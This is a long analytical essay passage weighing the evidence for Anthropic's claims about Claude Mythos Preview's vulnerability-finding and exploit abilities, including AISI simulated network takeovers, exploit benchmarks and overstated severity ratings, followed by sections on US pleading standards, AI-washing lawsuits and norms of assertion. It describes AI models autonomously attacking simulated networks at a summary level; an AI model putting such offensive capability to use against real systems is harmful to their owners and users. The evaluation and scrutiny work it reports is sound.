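The objection was fair, but some sceptics took it as a reason to disbelieve Anthropic's claim rather than to give it less weight. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* was right that the "thousands" rested on 198 manual reviews, but that doesn't make the announcement a sales pitch. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* emphasised that the model's 244-page system card gives no count of unknown flaws, but Anthropic published the number elsewhere on the same day, so its absence from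 the card proves little. Schneier and Lie also made a small error when they wrote that contractors had agreed with the model 198 times, because 198 was the number of reports the contractors had reviewed.

AISLE's experiment was a more direct challenge. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reported that all eight smaller or cheaper models tested recognised the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Results varied widely on the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and only one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning. Fort acknowledged that AISLE had picked out the relevant code for the models, and argued that a well-designed system could do the same. Schneier and Lie repeated the result without mentioning that AISLE had selected the code.

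Another test weakened Fort's argument more. A reader on X gave one of the small models the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. On 9 April Fort added a fuller test to his post, running six models three times each on both the flawed and the corrected code. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but they also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. They were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw when it was there as when it wasn't. If one piece of code in a thousand contained such a flaw, the models would raise roughly 670 false alarms for each real one. One model got all six of its runs right, though three correct runs on the corrected code can't rule out even a fairly high rate of false alarms. Fort deserves credit for publishing these results. The experiment lacked Mythos Preview's result on the same snippets, which AISLE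 had no way to obtain.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did have access to Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test in which AISI told the model to take over a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

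The institute cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to a forward scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, but still called the model "a big deal". Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, said in the same article that many of his colleagues thought it was about what they had expected.

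By the end of April, one capability claim no longer depended on Anthropic's word. AISI, a government body, had watched Mythos Preview attack a small, undefended network from start to finish. AISI had not examined the thousands of flaws, so its test was no evidence for them.

### May: two maintainers and a newer version

Daniel Stenberg of curl accepted an offer of access to the model, but the access never arrived, and someone else eventually ran the scan for him. He described the result in a blog post of 11 May and returned to it in his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team reviewed them for a few hours and found one low-severity flaw, three false alarms and one ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs with no security implications, almost none of them false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the hype had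 been "primarily marketing", but added that curl was only one program and that the model might do much better on others.

Mythos Preview did better on code from Symfony, which makes a widely used toolkit for building websites. Symfony says the model reported 19 vulnerabilities in its code and in a related project, and that its core team found all 19 to be real. Symfony had worked with Anthropic before, but it had no obvious reason to accept false reports about its own software. With no false alarms in 19 reports, we can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate for code like Symfony's is below about 15%.

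Curl's history helps reconcile the two results. Earlier AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes in the project, so few easy flaws remained. When real flaws are scarce, false alarms make up a larger share of the reports, even if the model is no more prone to them. But in late May curl still had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, one of which Mythos Preview had found. Some of the others may have been fixed before the scan, so the model didn't necessarily miss all eleven, but the count weakens the argument that there was nothing left to find.

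AISI meanwhile tested a newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that simulation before.

The increase from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement because each version had only ten attempts. The Wilson interval for the success rate is about 11% to 60% for the older version and 31% to 83% for the newer one. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would give the newer one at least six of the nine total successes about 18% of the time. The second simulation makes a real improvement more likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so the gap between three and six is equally weak evidence that Mythos Preview is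 better than GPT-5.5.

The change of version caused a good deal of confusion. Anthropic had given its partners the newer version in April. People who used AISI's first result to argue that Anthropic was exaggerating were discussing a weaker model than the one Anthropic was describing.

### 22 May: the severity ratings slip

In a 22 May update, also headed *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 findings in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be of high or critical severity.

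This is a fair test of the extrapolation from April, which failed it. A reviewer who agrees exactly with a rating of "high" or "critical" must also call the flaw high or critical, so exact agreement in this group can't have exceeded 62.4%, far below the interval of 84% to 93%. Neither sample was random, so the rate for all the findings is unknown. Anthropic applied the lower rate to the whole serious group and estimated that nearly 3,900 flaws would prove high or critical. That estimate depends on the unreviewed findings being as good as the reviewed ones.

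Maintainers' ratings were lower still. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* examines the 27 published flaws that had a number in the standard public catalogue. The model had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' assessments. The ratings matched in 13 of the 27 cases, and the model overstated the severity in 13 of the other 14. Maintainers know how people install their software, which is hard to tell from the code, though they may also prefer not to call their own mistakes critical. According to VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, Anthropic has since acknowledged that Claude overestimated severity.

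Help Net Security also wrote that Anthropic had pointed the model at 281 projects. Anthropic had disclosed flaws in 281 projects but had scanned more than three times as many, so a findings-per-project figure calculated from the article would be more than three times too high.

Anthropic's most widely quoted number that day was bigger and harder to check. The company said that it and its partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most of these were in the partners' own software and did not appear in the public counts. Some partners gave figures (Cloudflare reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical), but outsiders could only attribute the total to Anthropic, not confirm it.

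The results on exploits, the working attacks that someone builds from a flaw, were better for Anthropic. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results on two new academic tests. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known and repaired flaws in a browser component, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of attack on 21. No other model achieved it under the same conditions, though one did so twice with a private scaffold. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks using the intended flaw, against 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran its own models' trials, but the academics who built ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts, so this evidence is considerably stronger than a score from a private test.

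### 11 June: finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) clarified much of the argument by separating the model's ability to find flaws from its ability to exploit them. Epoch's researchers combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. They estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). They concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws.

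They were much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded high and critical flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase may reflect more searching rather than a better model, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and a company that searches far more will find more flaws with any decent model. Epoch AI thought that its advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered. The severity ratings cast some doubt on the claim of better judgment, although a model can overrate flaws and still rank them better than its predecessors did.

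A test by the security firm XBOW had come closer to holding the conditions fixed. It found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. By June, decent evidence supported the claim that Mythos Preview finds more flaws per attempt, but not the claim that it finds more per dollar.

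Epoch AI's synthesis was careful but lost a detail about the curl scan. It reported one flaw and four false positives, while Stenberg had classified the other four findings as three false positives and a real bug that wasn't a security problem.

### 2 November: 37,966 candidates

Anthropic keeps a page with a running count of its findings in open-source software. The May column below comes from a copy of that page, because Anthropic has since updated the original. The November column comes from the current version.

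| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The May column covers only Mythos Preview, while the November column covers findings from all of Anthropic's Claude models, including later ones, going back to November 2025. The difference between the columns therefore doesn't show how much Mythos Preview found over the summer, and the rise in the confirmation rate from 90.8% to 94.2% doesn't show that the model became more accurate.

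Several of the labels also need careful reading. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone has checked it. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied. "Confirmed" includes flaws that somebody else had already reported, and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they hardly matter in practice. This probably answers part of a complaint from VulnCheck, which doubted the confirmation rate (then 91.4%) because, after five months, the public ledger held more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. A duplicate is a real flaw, so the rate could be accurate even if the number of new discoveries was much lower than the number of confirmed flaws.

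Anthropic also chose and pays the six firms. They have reputations to protect and rejected 367 findings, so their verdicts are much stronger evidence than the company's word, but a firm that hopes for more work has some reason to agree with Anthropic. The 629 patches are more independent evidence, because maintainers decide for themselves what to fix. But patches lag well behind discoveries, and Anthropic may not know of all of them.

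The reviewers had not seen 31,590 of the candidates. The share of all candidates that were real could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if all of those were false alarms, to 99%, if all of them were real. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the reviewed candidates compare with the others, and Anthropic says it gives priority to the more serious ones.

Anthropic stopped having every report reviewed before sending it to maintainers. In April, Carlini and colleagues had said that contractors would validate every report first, and promised to announce any change. In May, Anthropic explained that some maintainers had asked for unreviewed reports. In November, it described such requests as only one of the reasons for skipping the review. By then, 63% of all its reports had gone out unreviewed, leaving maintainers to check them.

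An outsider could now say that firms working for Anthropic had confirmed about 6,000 findings from its models, and that maintainers had fixed more than 600. Saying "Mythos found 38,000 vulnerabilities" would misstate both the source of the findings and the number of vulnerabilities.

### Scoring both sides

| Claim | Side | Score in November |
|---|---|---|
| The model found serious flaws that people had missed for decades. | Believers | Right |
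| It had found thousands of high-severity flaws by 7 April. | Believers | Plausible but unproved. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 as high or critical by 22 May, and the totals don't show how many of those Anthropic already had on 7 April. |
| Reviewers would go on agreeing with its severity ratings. | Believers | Wrong |
| It found flaws in every major operating system and browser. | Believers | Partly confirmed. Public records include Linux, FreeBSD and Firefox, but the ledger covers only open-source software, so it can't confirm anything about Windows. |
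| It was a leap in exploiting flaws. | Believers | Right |
| It was a leap in finding them. | Believers | Unsettled, especially for a fixed budget |
| Anthropic had not given a false-alarm rate. | Sceptics | Right in April, and still right about the unreviewed candidates |
| Nobody independent had validated the claims. | Sceptics | Right on 7 April. AISI's test soon overtook it for simulated attacks, but not for the "thousands". |
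| Small, cheap models can do the same. | Sceptics | Wrong as people usually repeat it. AISLE showed that they could analyse some of the flaws once somebody had picked out the code. |
| The excitement was mostly marketing. | Sceptics | Reasonable about curl, wrong about exploits |

The sceptics were more accurate when they described what Anthropic had left out than when they guessed what the missing figures would show. The believers guessed better about the model's abilities, but many of them treated a provisional extrapolation as a count. By November, no one would have had to retract an April statement that the model was probably a real advance, that the number of serious flaws was unverified and that the severity ratings might not hold.

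The largest open question is what share of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates are real. Anthropic could answer it to within about five percentage points by having the firms check 400 of them, chosen at random. This would be a fairly small job for the firms, which have already reviewed almost sixteen times that many candidates.

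## What pleading standards teach about accusing without access

Anthropic can check its own unreviewed findings at any time, but an outsider who suspects that a developer has exaggerated or is hiding something usually can't prove it, because the proof is in the developer's files. People who sue companies have the same difficulty. A US lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes what they say the defendant did wrong. The plaintiff can demand the defendant's documents and question its staff under oath only later, in the stage called discovery. Before then, the defendant often files a motion to dismiss, asking the judge to end the case. The judge must then decide how much a plaintiff needs to know before the court will force the defendant to open its files.

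### From "no set of facts" to plausibility

For fifty years, an accuser needed to know very little to start a lawsuit. In *Conley v. Gibson* (1957), Black railroad workers alleged that their union local had refused to protect them against discriminatory firings, and the union objected that they had given too little detail. The Supreme Court sided with the workers and wrote that a judge should dismiss a complaint only if it was beyond doubt that the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would justify a win. Read literally, this let through almost any accusation that could be true. "Marram faked Tern's results" would have passed, since an email proving it might turn up later.

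The Court abandoned that wording in a case about telephone companies. After the break-up of AT&T in 1984, regional companies had monopolies on local service, and a 1996 law required them to share their networks with new competitors. William Twombly and another customer sued the four regional companies that remained, alleging that they had agreed to obstruct the newcomers and stay out of one another's territories. US law forbids such an agreement, but it allows companies to behave alike without one. The customers pointed to the companies' similar behaviour and to a remark by Richard Notebaert, Qwest's chief executive, that competing in a neighbour's territory might be "a good way to turn a quick dollar" but wasn't right. They had no witness to an agreement and no document recording one.

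In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, Justice Souter (2007) wrote for seven justices that this was not enough. Each company had good reason to resist the newcomers whatever the others did, because the law made it supply them with equipment at wholesale rates. The companies' failure to enter one another's territories had "an obvious alternative explanation". They had grown up as monopolies, were content to remain so, and expected their neighbours to stay in their own territories too. Notebaert's remark also looked different in context, because he had said in the same newspaper article that entering new markets in this way would not be "a sustainable economic model". Anyone who bases an accusation on an executive's quotation should read the whole interview first.

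The likelihood ratio helps explain the result. The companies would have behaved in much the same way with or without an agreement, so their behaviour was hardly evidence of one, no matter how much of it the customers described.

Under the new rule, the facts in a complaint must move the claim "from conceivable to plausible". They must give the judge a reasonable expectation that discovery will turn up evidence. A claim can be plausible without being probable, so a case can go ahead even if the judge thinks the plaintiff will probably lose. The Court worried mainly about expense. Souter cited a report that discovery can account for as much as 90% of the cost of a lawsuit when the parties use it actively, and he feared that companies would pay to settle weak cases rather than go through it.

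The Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) applied the rule to all federal civil cases and set out a test in two steps.

1. Set aside statements that are only conclusions, such as "the defendants conspired".
2. Assume that the remaining facts are true, and ask whether they make it plausible that the defendant is liable.

Federal agents arrested Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim, two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials later kept him locked down for 23 hours a day in a maximum-security unit in Brooklyn. He sued former Attorney General John Ashcroft and FBI director Robert Mueller, alleging that they had adopted the policy behind his treatment because of the detainees' race, religion or nationality.

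At the first step, the majority set aside Iqbal's allegation that Ashcroft was the "principal architect" of a discriminatory policy because he had stated it without supporting facts, not because they found it fanciful. Two factual allegations remained: that the FBI had detained thousands of Arab Muslim men, and that both officials had approved harsh confinement for detainees until the FBI cleared them. Five justices thought a lawful search for associates of 19 Arab Muslim hijackers was a more likely explanation, so Iqbal lost. Souter, who had written *Twombly*, was one of the four dissenters. Since he disagreed with the majority about how to apply his own test, outsiders shouldn't expect it to give mechanical answers.

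The line between a fact and a conclusion is particularly blurred. Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Twombly*, pointed to a model complaint long included in the federal rules, in which the plaintiff states that on 1 June 1936 the defendant "negligently drove" a car into him on Boylston Street in Boston. "Negligently" is a conclusion, and the model gives no facts to support it. Souter replied that a driver who received this complaint would know what to answer, because it gave a date and a place, while the telephone companies in *Twombly* could not tell which of them had supposedly agreed, through whom, or when. A useful test for any public accusation is whether the accused would know what to answer. For example, Marram can do little except deny the claim "Marram rigs its tests", but it can give a specific answer to "Marram reran the failed trials on 3 March".

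### When the facts are in the other side's hands

If courts applied this rule without any allowance for secrecy, a defendant could escape a claim by keeping the relevant facts secret. Courts therefore let a plaintiff allege some things "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes them but doesn't know them first-hand.

Syfert's *Arista Records, LLC v. Doe 3* (2010) reproduces the leading appeals court opinion on this. Record companies had sued 16 people for sharing music online, but knew them only by their IP addresses. They needed a subpoena to get the names from the State University of New York at Albany, which had provided the internet connections. One defendant, "Doe 3", argued that after *Twombly* the companies needed a sworn statement from whoever had examined and listened to the files on each person's computer.

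The court disagreed. A plaintiff may plead on information and belief if the facts are "peculiarly within the possession and control of the defendant", or if other facts make the belief plausible. The record companies had such facts. For each defendant, they listed the IP address, the date and time, the file-sharing network, six to ten of the songs and the owner of each copyright. They mainly lacked the name of the person responsible, which the university could supply.

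Accusers can use "information and belief" to fill a narrow gap between known facts, but they still need the facts. Twombly and his fellow customer used the phrase when they alleged that the telephone companies had an agreement, and they lost.

A reporter could use the same wording about Marram: "We believe that Marram left failed runs out of its results. Two testers told us that they deleted such runs, and only Marram has the complete log." Readers then know what the reporter believes, why, and what prevents the reporter from confirming it. If the only reason given were "because companies always do," the reporter would be offering no facts about Marram to support the belief.

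### Accusations of fraud

An accusation of fraud can ruin a reputation even if it fails, so courts require more detail in fraud claims. Under Rule 9(b) of the federal civil rules, a plaintiff must describe the circumstances of a fraud "with particularity", but may state in general terms what the defendant knew or intended. A federal appeals court explained in 1990 that this means giving the who, what, when, where and how, as in the first paragraph of a newspaper story.

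In 1995, Congress made the rule stricter still for investors who sue over misleading statements. They must identify each statement, explain why it was misleading, and give facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, which means an intention to deceive or, in many courts, extreme recklessness. The Supreme Court explained "strong inference" in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007, available on FindLaw).

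Notebaert was also the chief executive in that case, in an earlier job at Tellabs, a maker of fibre-optic equipment. Shareholders alleged that he had assured investors demand for the company's main product was growing when it was falling, and that the next model was ready for delivery when it wasn't. The share price reached $67 during those months and fell to $15.87 after the company admitted demand had dropped. The shareholders drew on 27 confidential sources.

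Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that an investor's complaint survives only if a reasonable person would find the inference of deceit cogent and at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Facts that merely allow the inference are not enough. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges let the shareholders proceed because they thought managers were very unlikely to have been innocently misinformed about products so important to the company.

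Ginsburg's test favors the accuser when the competing inferences are equally strong. Justice Scalia objected that if someone stole a jade falcon from a room that only A and B could enter, nobody would say there was a "strong inference" that B was the thief. Ginsburg answered that the police and the falcon's owner would probably find the inference quite strong, and certainly strong enough to investigate further.

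Outside court, the same evidence can justify a question without justifying an accusation. If either A or B stole a falcon, and each is equally likely to have done it, the chance that B did it is 50%. That easily justifies asking B where he was, but a newspaper that printed "B stole the falcon" would be wrong half the time. A reporter who finds that a Marram executive announced a false figure is often in this position, because the executive may have lied or may have trusted a bad spreadsheet. The reporter should say that the figure was false and ask what the executive knew.

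### AI claims in court

CRA's *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) counts 87 investor class actions over AI-related statements between 2021 and March 2026. The consultancy put 37 of them in the category of "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a company's AI can do. A larger number, 67, concerned demand for AI products or the money they would earn. (Many suits fall into both categories.)

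Lawyers at Alston & Bird, a firm that advises companies, reviewed the nine rulings on motions to dismiss in suits filed from January 2023 to June 2025. They reported in Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) that judges granted all nine motions in whole or in part. In some of these cases, investors kept the claims for which they had better facts.

| Company's statement | What investors offered | Ruling |
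|---|---|---|
| Tesla's cars could complete drives with no human intervention. | A former insider's word that the Autopilot department "absolutely" knew this was exaggerated | Dismissed. The investors had no specific facts from the time showing that the cars couldn't do it. |
| Cruise's self-driving cars were "safer than a human driver". | Descriptions of the cars driving erratically | Dismissed. The investors had not compared the cars with human drivers, who also drive erratically. |
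| Cruise's cars were "fully driverless". | Evidence that people helped to operate the cars remotely | Dismissed. The company had disclosed the remote operators. |
| Cruise's cars ran with "the human out of the loop". | The same evidence | Survived. A reasonable investor could take this to mean no human input at all. |
| GigaCloud, an online marketplace, used "complex AI software". | Employees' accounts of manual calculations and 100 IT staff | Survived |

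These judges often asked the questions a careful reader asks about any capability claim. The first Cruise statement compared the cars with people, so evidence about the cars alone could not refute it. The last two statements in the table were about whether software or people did the work, and in both cases the investors could describe what the people did.

A New Jersey ruling shows how an accuser can lose by claiming too much. Investors in the data company Innodata alleged that it "did no artificial intelligence itself" and only supplied labour to companies that did. Judge Jamel Semper dismissed the suit on 27 April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Innodata Defeats Investor Suit Over ‘Rudimentary’ AI Offerings* (2026), the investors' own witnesses, all former employees, admitted that Innodata had at least one working AI product. That refuted "no artificial intelligence", but it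 would hardly have weakened a claim that the company had much less AI than it advertised. MLex's *Innodata gets investor's amended US claims dismissed* (2026) adds that the complaint had too little detail to show that the former employees were in a position to know. Anyone who relies on insiders should therefore describe those insiders' jobs as closely as confidentiality allows.

Semper let the investors try again, and he did not find that Innodata's statements about its AI were true. A ruling on a motion to dismiss decides only whether the accusers have alleged enough, not whether their allegations are true. The same limit applies to a New York ruling of 11 August 2026 in favour of TELUS International, which investors had accused of misleading them about its AI capabilities, among other things. According to A&O Shearman's *Southern District of New York Grants Motion to Dismiss Securities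 Class Action*, the judge found that the investors had not adequately alleged either a misleading statement or an intention to deceive.

### Why vague boasts are safe

A company's statement can't support a fraud claim if courts regard it as **puffery**, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In *Operational AI Washing*, King, Roman and Lucien (2026) give "AI-first" and "transformative technology" as examples, and contrast them with statements that could be shown to be false, such as a measured gain in efficiency or a number of jobs that AI has replaced. The three are defence lawyers who advise colleagues to classify a client's statements as puffery "aggressively", so they may count too many statements as puffery. But they admit that the defence fails when a company combines its praise with specific figures, or makes it around the time that its own data show the opposite.

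Courts treat specific statements differently from vague ones because a buyer can rely on a specific statement and a judge can test it. No evidence could settle whether Tern is "transforming infrastructure security". But if Marram says that Tern scans pump software with no human review, investors may pay more for the company because of that claim, and one reviewer's timesheet could prove it false.

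A Delaware ruling this spring applied the distinction to AI. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the state's Court of Chancery, granted partial summary judgment in a fraud case, deciding part of it on the evidence without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes her decision as a warning that Delaware courts won't always excuse AI washing as puffery. A company that attracts investment by presenting its AI as a working product may be liable for fraud if the product doesn't work. Because she ruled on evidence rather than allegations, her decision is a stronger result for an accuser than surviving a motion to dismiss.

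Even informal remarks can be specific enough for a fraud claim to survive dismissal. According to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Chancery Holds Specific Oral Statements About Post-Closing Plans May Exceed Mere Puffery*, a magistrate of the same court declined in March 2026 to dismiss fraud claims based on a company's alleged oral statements about its plans. The case did not involve AI, but it may be relevant to what AI executives say in their many interviews.

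The vagueness that protects a boast in court also makes it hard for critics to disprove. A critic can't show that Marram "lied" when it called Tern transformative, because that claim was never definite enough to be false. The accusation "Tern is snake oil" is also too vague to test. Critics should find the most specific claim Marram made and test that.

### Two accusations against Marram

Outsiders most often accuse AI developers of overstating a model's abilities or hiding them. Here is each accusation in a version that would fail the *Iqbal* test and one that should pass.

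| Accusation | Failing version | Passing version |
|---|---|---|
| Marram overstated its model. | "Marram is lying about Tern. It profits from hype, it won't release the model, and it has never published its false alarms." | "On 3 March Marram said that Tern finds 60% of flaws with one attempt per program. Two people who ran the trials say that staff reran the failures and counted the later successes. One kept a log, which shows 31% on first attempts. We believe that the 60% includes reruns, but only Marram has the full record." |
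| Marram is hiding a capability. | "Marram claims that Tern can't write a working attack, but it would say that. It has hired weapons experts and cut off outside testers. What is it hiding?" | "On 1 May Marram reported that Tern had failed to write a working attack on any of ten pump controllers. The maker of one says that Marram had privately sent it such an attack on 20 April, with a note crediting Tern. We believe that Marram knew of at least one success when it published the report." |

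The first step removes "lying" from the first failing version because it is a conclusion. The remaining facts are that Marram wants to make money, keeps its model private and hasn't published a number. All of them would probably be true of an honest company too. Marram's silence about false alarms lowers a reader's estimate of Tern, but it is weak evidence of a lie.

The passing version gives a date, a figure, two people who were present and a document, but it doesn't use the word "lying". To use it, the accuser would need facts about what somebody at Marram knew, for example that the executive who announced 60% had received the log the day before. Even then, the accuser should consider innocent explanations, such as that the log might cover only the hardest programs or that the executive might not have opened it.

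The failing version of the second accusation has the same weakness as the *Twombly* complaint, because the conduct it cites has innocent explanations. A developer hires weapons experts to find out whether its model is dangerous, and it may restrict outside testing because it is short of staff. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that Marram is hiding something. If she thinks a company would do these things 90% of the time when it had something to hide and 80% of the time when it didn't, her suspicion rises only to about 11%. The private attack is much better evidence. If she would expect to see something like it half the time from a company hiding a success and 2% of the time otherwise, the attack alone would raise her suspicion from 10% to about 74%.

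The remaining 26% includes some realistic possibilities that the accuser should put to Marram before publishing. A research version of Tern with extra tools may have written the attack, while the report covered the version Marram plans to sell. Or an engineer may have finished an attack that Tern started.

The failing version also has a flaw that new facts couldn't fix. Its author treats Marram's denial as a sign of guilt, and would surely treat a confession as proof. Marram's answer can't be evidence for the accusation if every possible answer would be counted as confirming it.

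Accusations of hiding a capability are harder to support than accusations of overstatement, because the accuser has no boast to check. They also seem to be rare in court. CRA classified only one of the 87 suits in its count as involving undisclosed AI use, which is different from concealing what an AI can do.

### Does the test shut out people without access?

Stevens objected that the Court in *Twombly* had dismissed the customers' claim of an illegal agreement before the companies had even denied making one. He accepted that discovery could be enormously expensive, but wanted judges to control the cost by limiting it, for example by letting the customers first question a few executives, such as Notebaert, under oath. His objection is strongest for wrongs that happen in private. Iqbal, for example, could describe his cell in detail but had no way to learn what Ashcroft and Mueller had said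 to each other about people like him.

Researchers have tried to measure how many plaintiffs the new test shut out. An early U.S. Courts review of appeals court decisions found no sign that *Iqbal* had dramatically changed how judges assessed complaints. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, then compared motions from 2006 and 2010 in 23 district courts, excluding cases brought by prisoners or people without lawyers. Defendants filed motions to dismiss in about 6% of cases in 2010, up from 4%. Judges granted about three-quarters of the motions at least in part, up from two-thirds. But after adjusting for the mix of cases, the researchers found no general increase in dismissals that gave the plaintiff no chance to amend the complaint, though they did find one in suits over mortgage loans.

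These rates can hide a large effect, because lawyers may respond to a harder test by filing fewer weak cases. The remaining cases are then stronger, so judges may dismiss the same share as before. The economist and law professor Jonah Gelbach reanalysed the agency's data with this in mind. He estimated that the change had harmed plaintiffs in at least 15 to 21% of the cases in which defendants filed such motions, depending on the type of case. His estimate still can't include people who never sued. Together these results suggest a moderate effect, which a simple comparison of dismissal rates would understate.

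The test probably most favours accusers who have inside sources. The GigaCloud investors had employees who could describe the manual work, and an outsider with the same suspicion but no such contacts would probably have lost. A developer whose staff are loyal, or afraid of losing their jobs, is therefore harder to sue successfully than one that behaves just as badly but has former employees who will talk. Such a developer is also harder to report on, so a lack of well-supported accusations is only weak evidence that a developer has done nothing wrong.

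### A public accusation opens no files

A plaintiff who passes the plausibility test gets access to evidence. The court can order the defendant to hand over documents, and witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution. The test can be fairly lenient, and judges assume that the facts in a complaint are true, because both sides will get the chance to check those facts later.

A newspaper or researcher who makes an equally plausible accusation gets no such right, so the log that would settle the matter may never become public. The accusation might circulate for years without anybody confirming or refuting it. An outsider also can't assume, as the judge does, that the alleged facts are true. Before publishing the first accusation in the table, a reporter would have to check that the two testers worked on the trials and that the log is genuine. US law usually protects what people say in a complaint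 from defamation claims, but it gives much less protection to a reporter who makes the same accusation independently.

Plausibility is therefore too low a standard for stating an accusation as fact. It is a sensible standard for publishing well-checked facts with the suspicion they raise, or for taking them to someone who can compel an answer. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission can investigate. Shareholders in a Delaware company can sometimes demand to inspect its books if they have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing.

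Plausibility is too high a standard for asking questions. The Supreme Court raised the pleading standard because discovery can cost a defendant millions of dollars. Answering an email about whether the 60% included reruns would cost Marram almost nothing, so the reporter doesn't need two witnesses and a log before sending it.

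## How much evidence an assertion needs

A plausible suspicion entitles a reporter to question Marram, but not to write that Marram padded its results or that Tern can stop a pump. For about thirty years, philosophers have argued over what a speaker needs before asserting something outright. Most of their examples involve dogs, lottery tickets and schoolteachers, but the rules they propose apply to claims about AI models with little adjustment.

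### Knowing it, or having good reason to believe it

Timothy Williamson proposed in 1996 that people should assert only what they know. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, he thinks this rule is part of what asserting is, much as the rules of chess are part of chess. Someone who asserts without knowing lacks the authority to do so, like someone who gives orders without the rank to give them.

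The evidence for this rule comes from how people talk. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. A listener can answer almost any flat statement with "How do you know?", and the speaker can't reply that she never claimed to know. If she answers "Well, I think so", she has replaced her statement with a weaker one. Many people also feel it's wrong to say flatly that a lottery ticket will lose, even at odds of ten million to one. Williamson argues that this is because nobody knows it will lose until the draw.

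Other philosophers find the rule too strict. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argues that people sometimes assert things they don't know without deserving criticism, and that a claim only has to be reasonable for the speaker to believe. She imagines Stella, a devout teacher who recognises that the evidence for evolution is overwhelming and teaches it to her pupils, but can't bring herself to believe it. Stella doesn't know what she is telling them, since knowing something requires believing it, but few people would say that she does anything wrong. Igor Douven proposes a similar rule, that a claim must be rationally credible. Both philosophers then have to explain why sentences like the one about dogs sound so odd, because their rules seem to allow them.

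Suppose a reporter wants to write "Tern can write a working attack on a pump", and her only evidence is an announcement that makes the claim about 66% likely. She doesn't know that it's true, and a one-in-three chance of error makes it hardly reasonable to believe outright. She could normally satisfy both rules without running Tern herself, for example if the pump maker's own engineers had watched Tern do it and told her so.

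But suppose those engineers had left a password in the test controller, and nobody noticed until after she published. On Williamson's view she broke the rule but has a good excuse, while on Lackey's she did nothing wrong. She has to print a correction either way. She couldn't have told at the time that her reasonable belief fell short of knowledge, so she would have done the same thing following either rule.

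They give different advice when the speaker can see the gap, as with the lottery ticket. By May, reviewers had judged about 90% of the serious Mythos Preview findings they examined to be real. Someone who says of an unreviewed finding "this flaw is real" may have good odds of being right, but she doesn't know that the flaw is real. She should give the rate and say which findings it covers.

Under Sanford Goldberg's rule, the standard of evidence can vary with what speaker and audience both take for granted, including how good the available information is. That is why an engineer can tell colleagues over dinner that "Tern can break anything" without misleading them: they all know how little anyone has seen. A newspaper's readers don't share that background, so a reporter who quotes the remark should supply it.

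### Hedges and attributions

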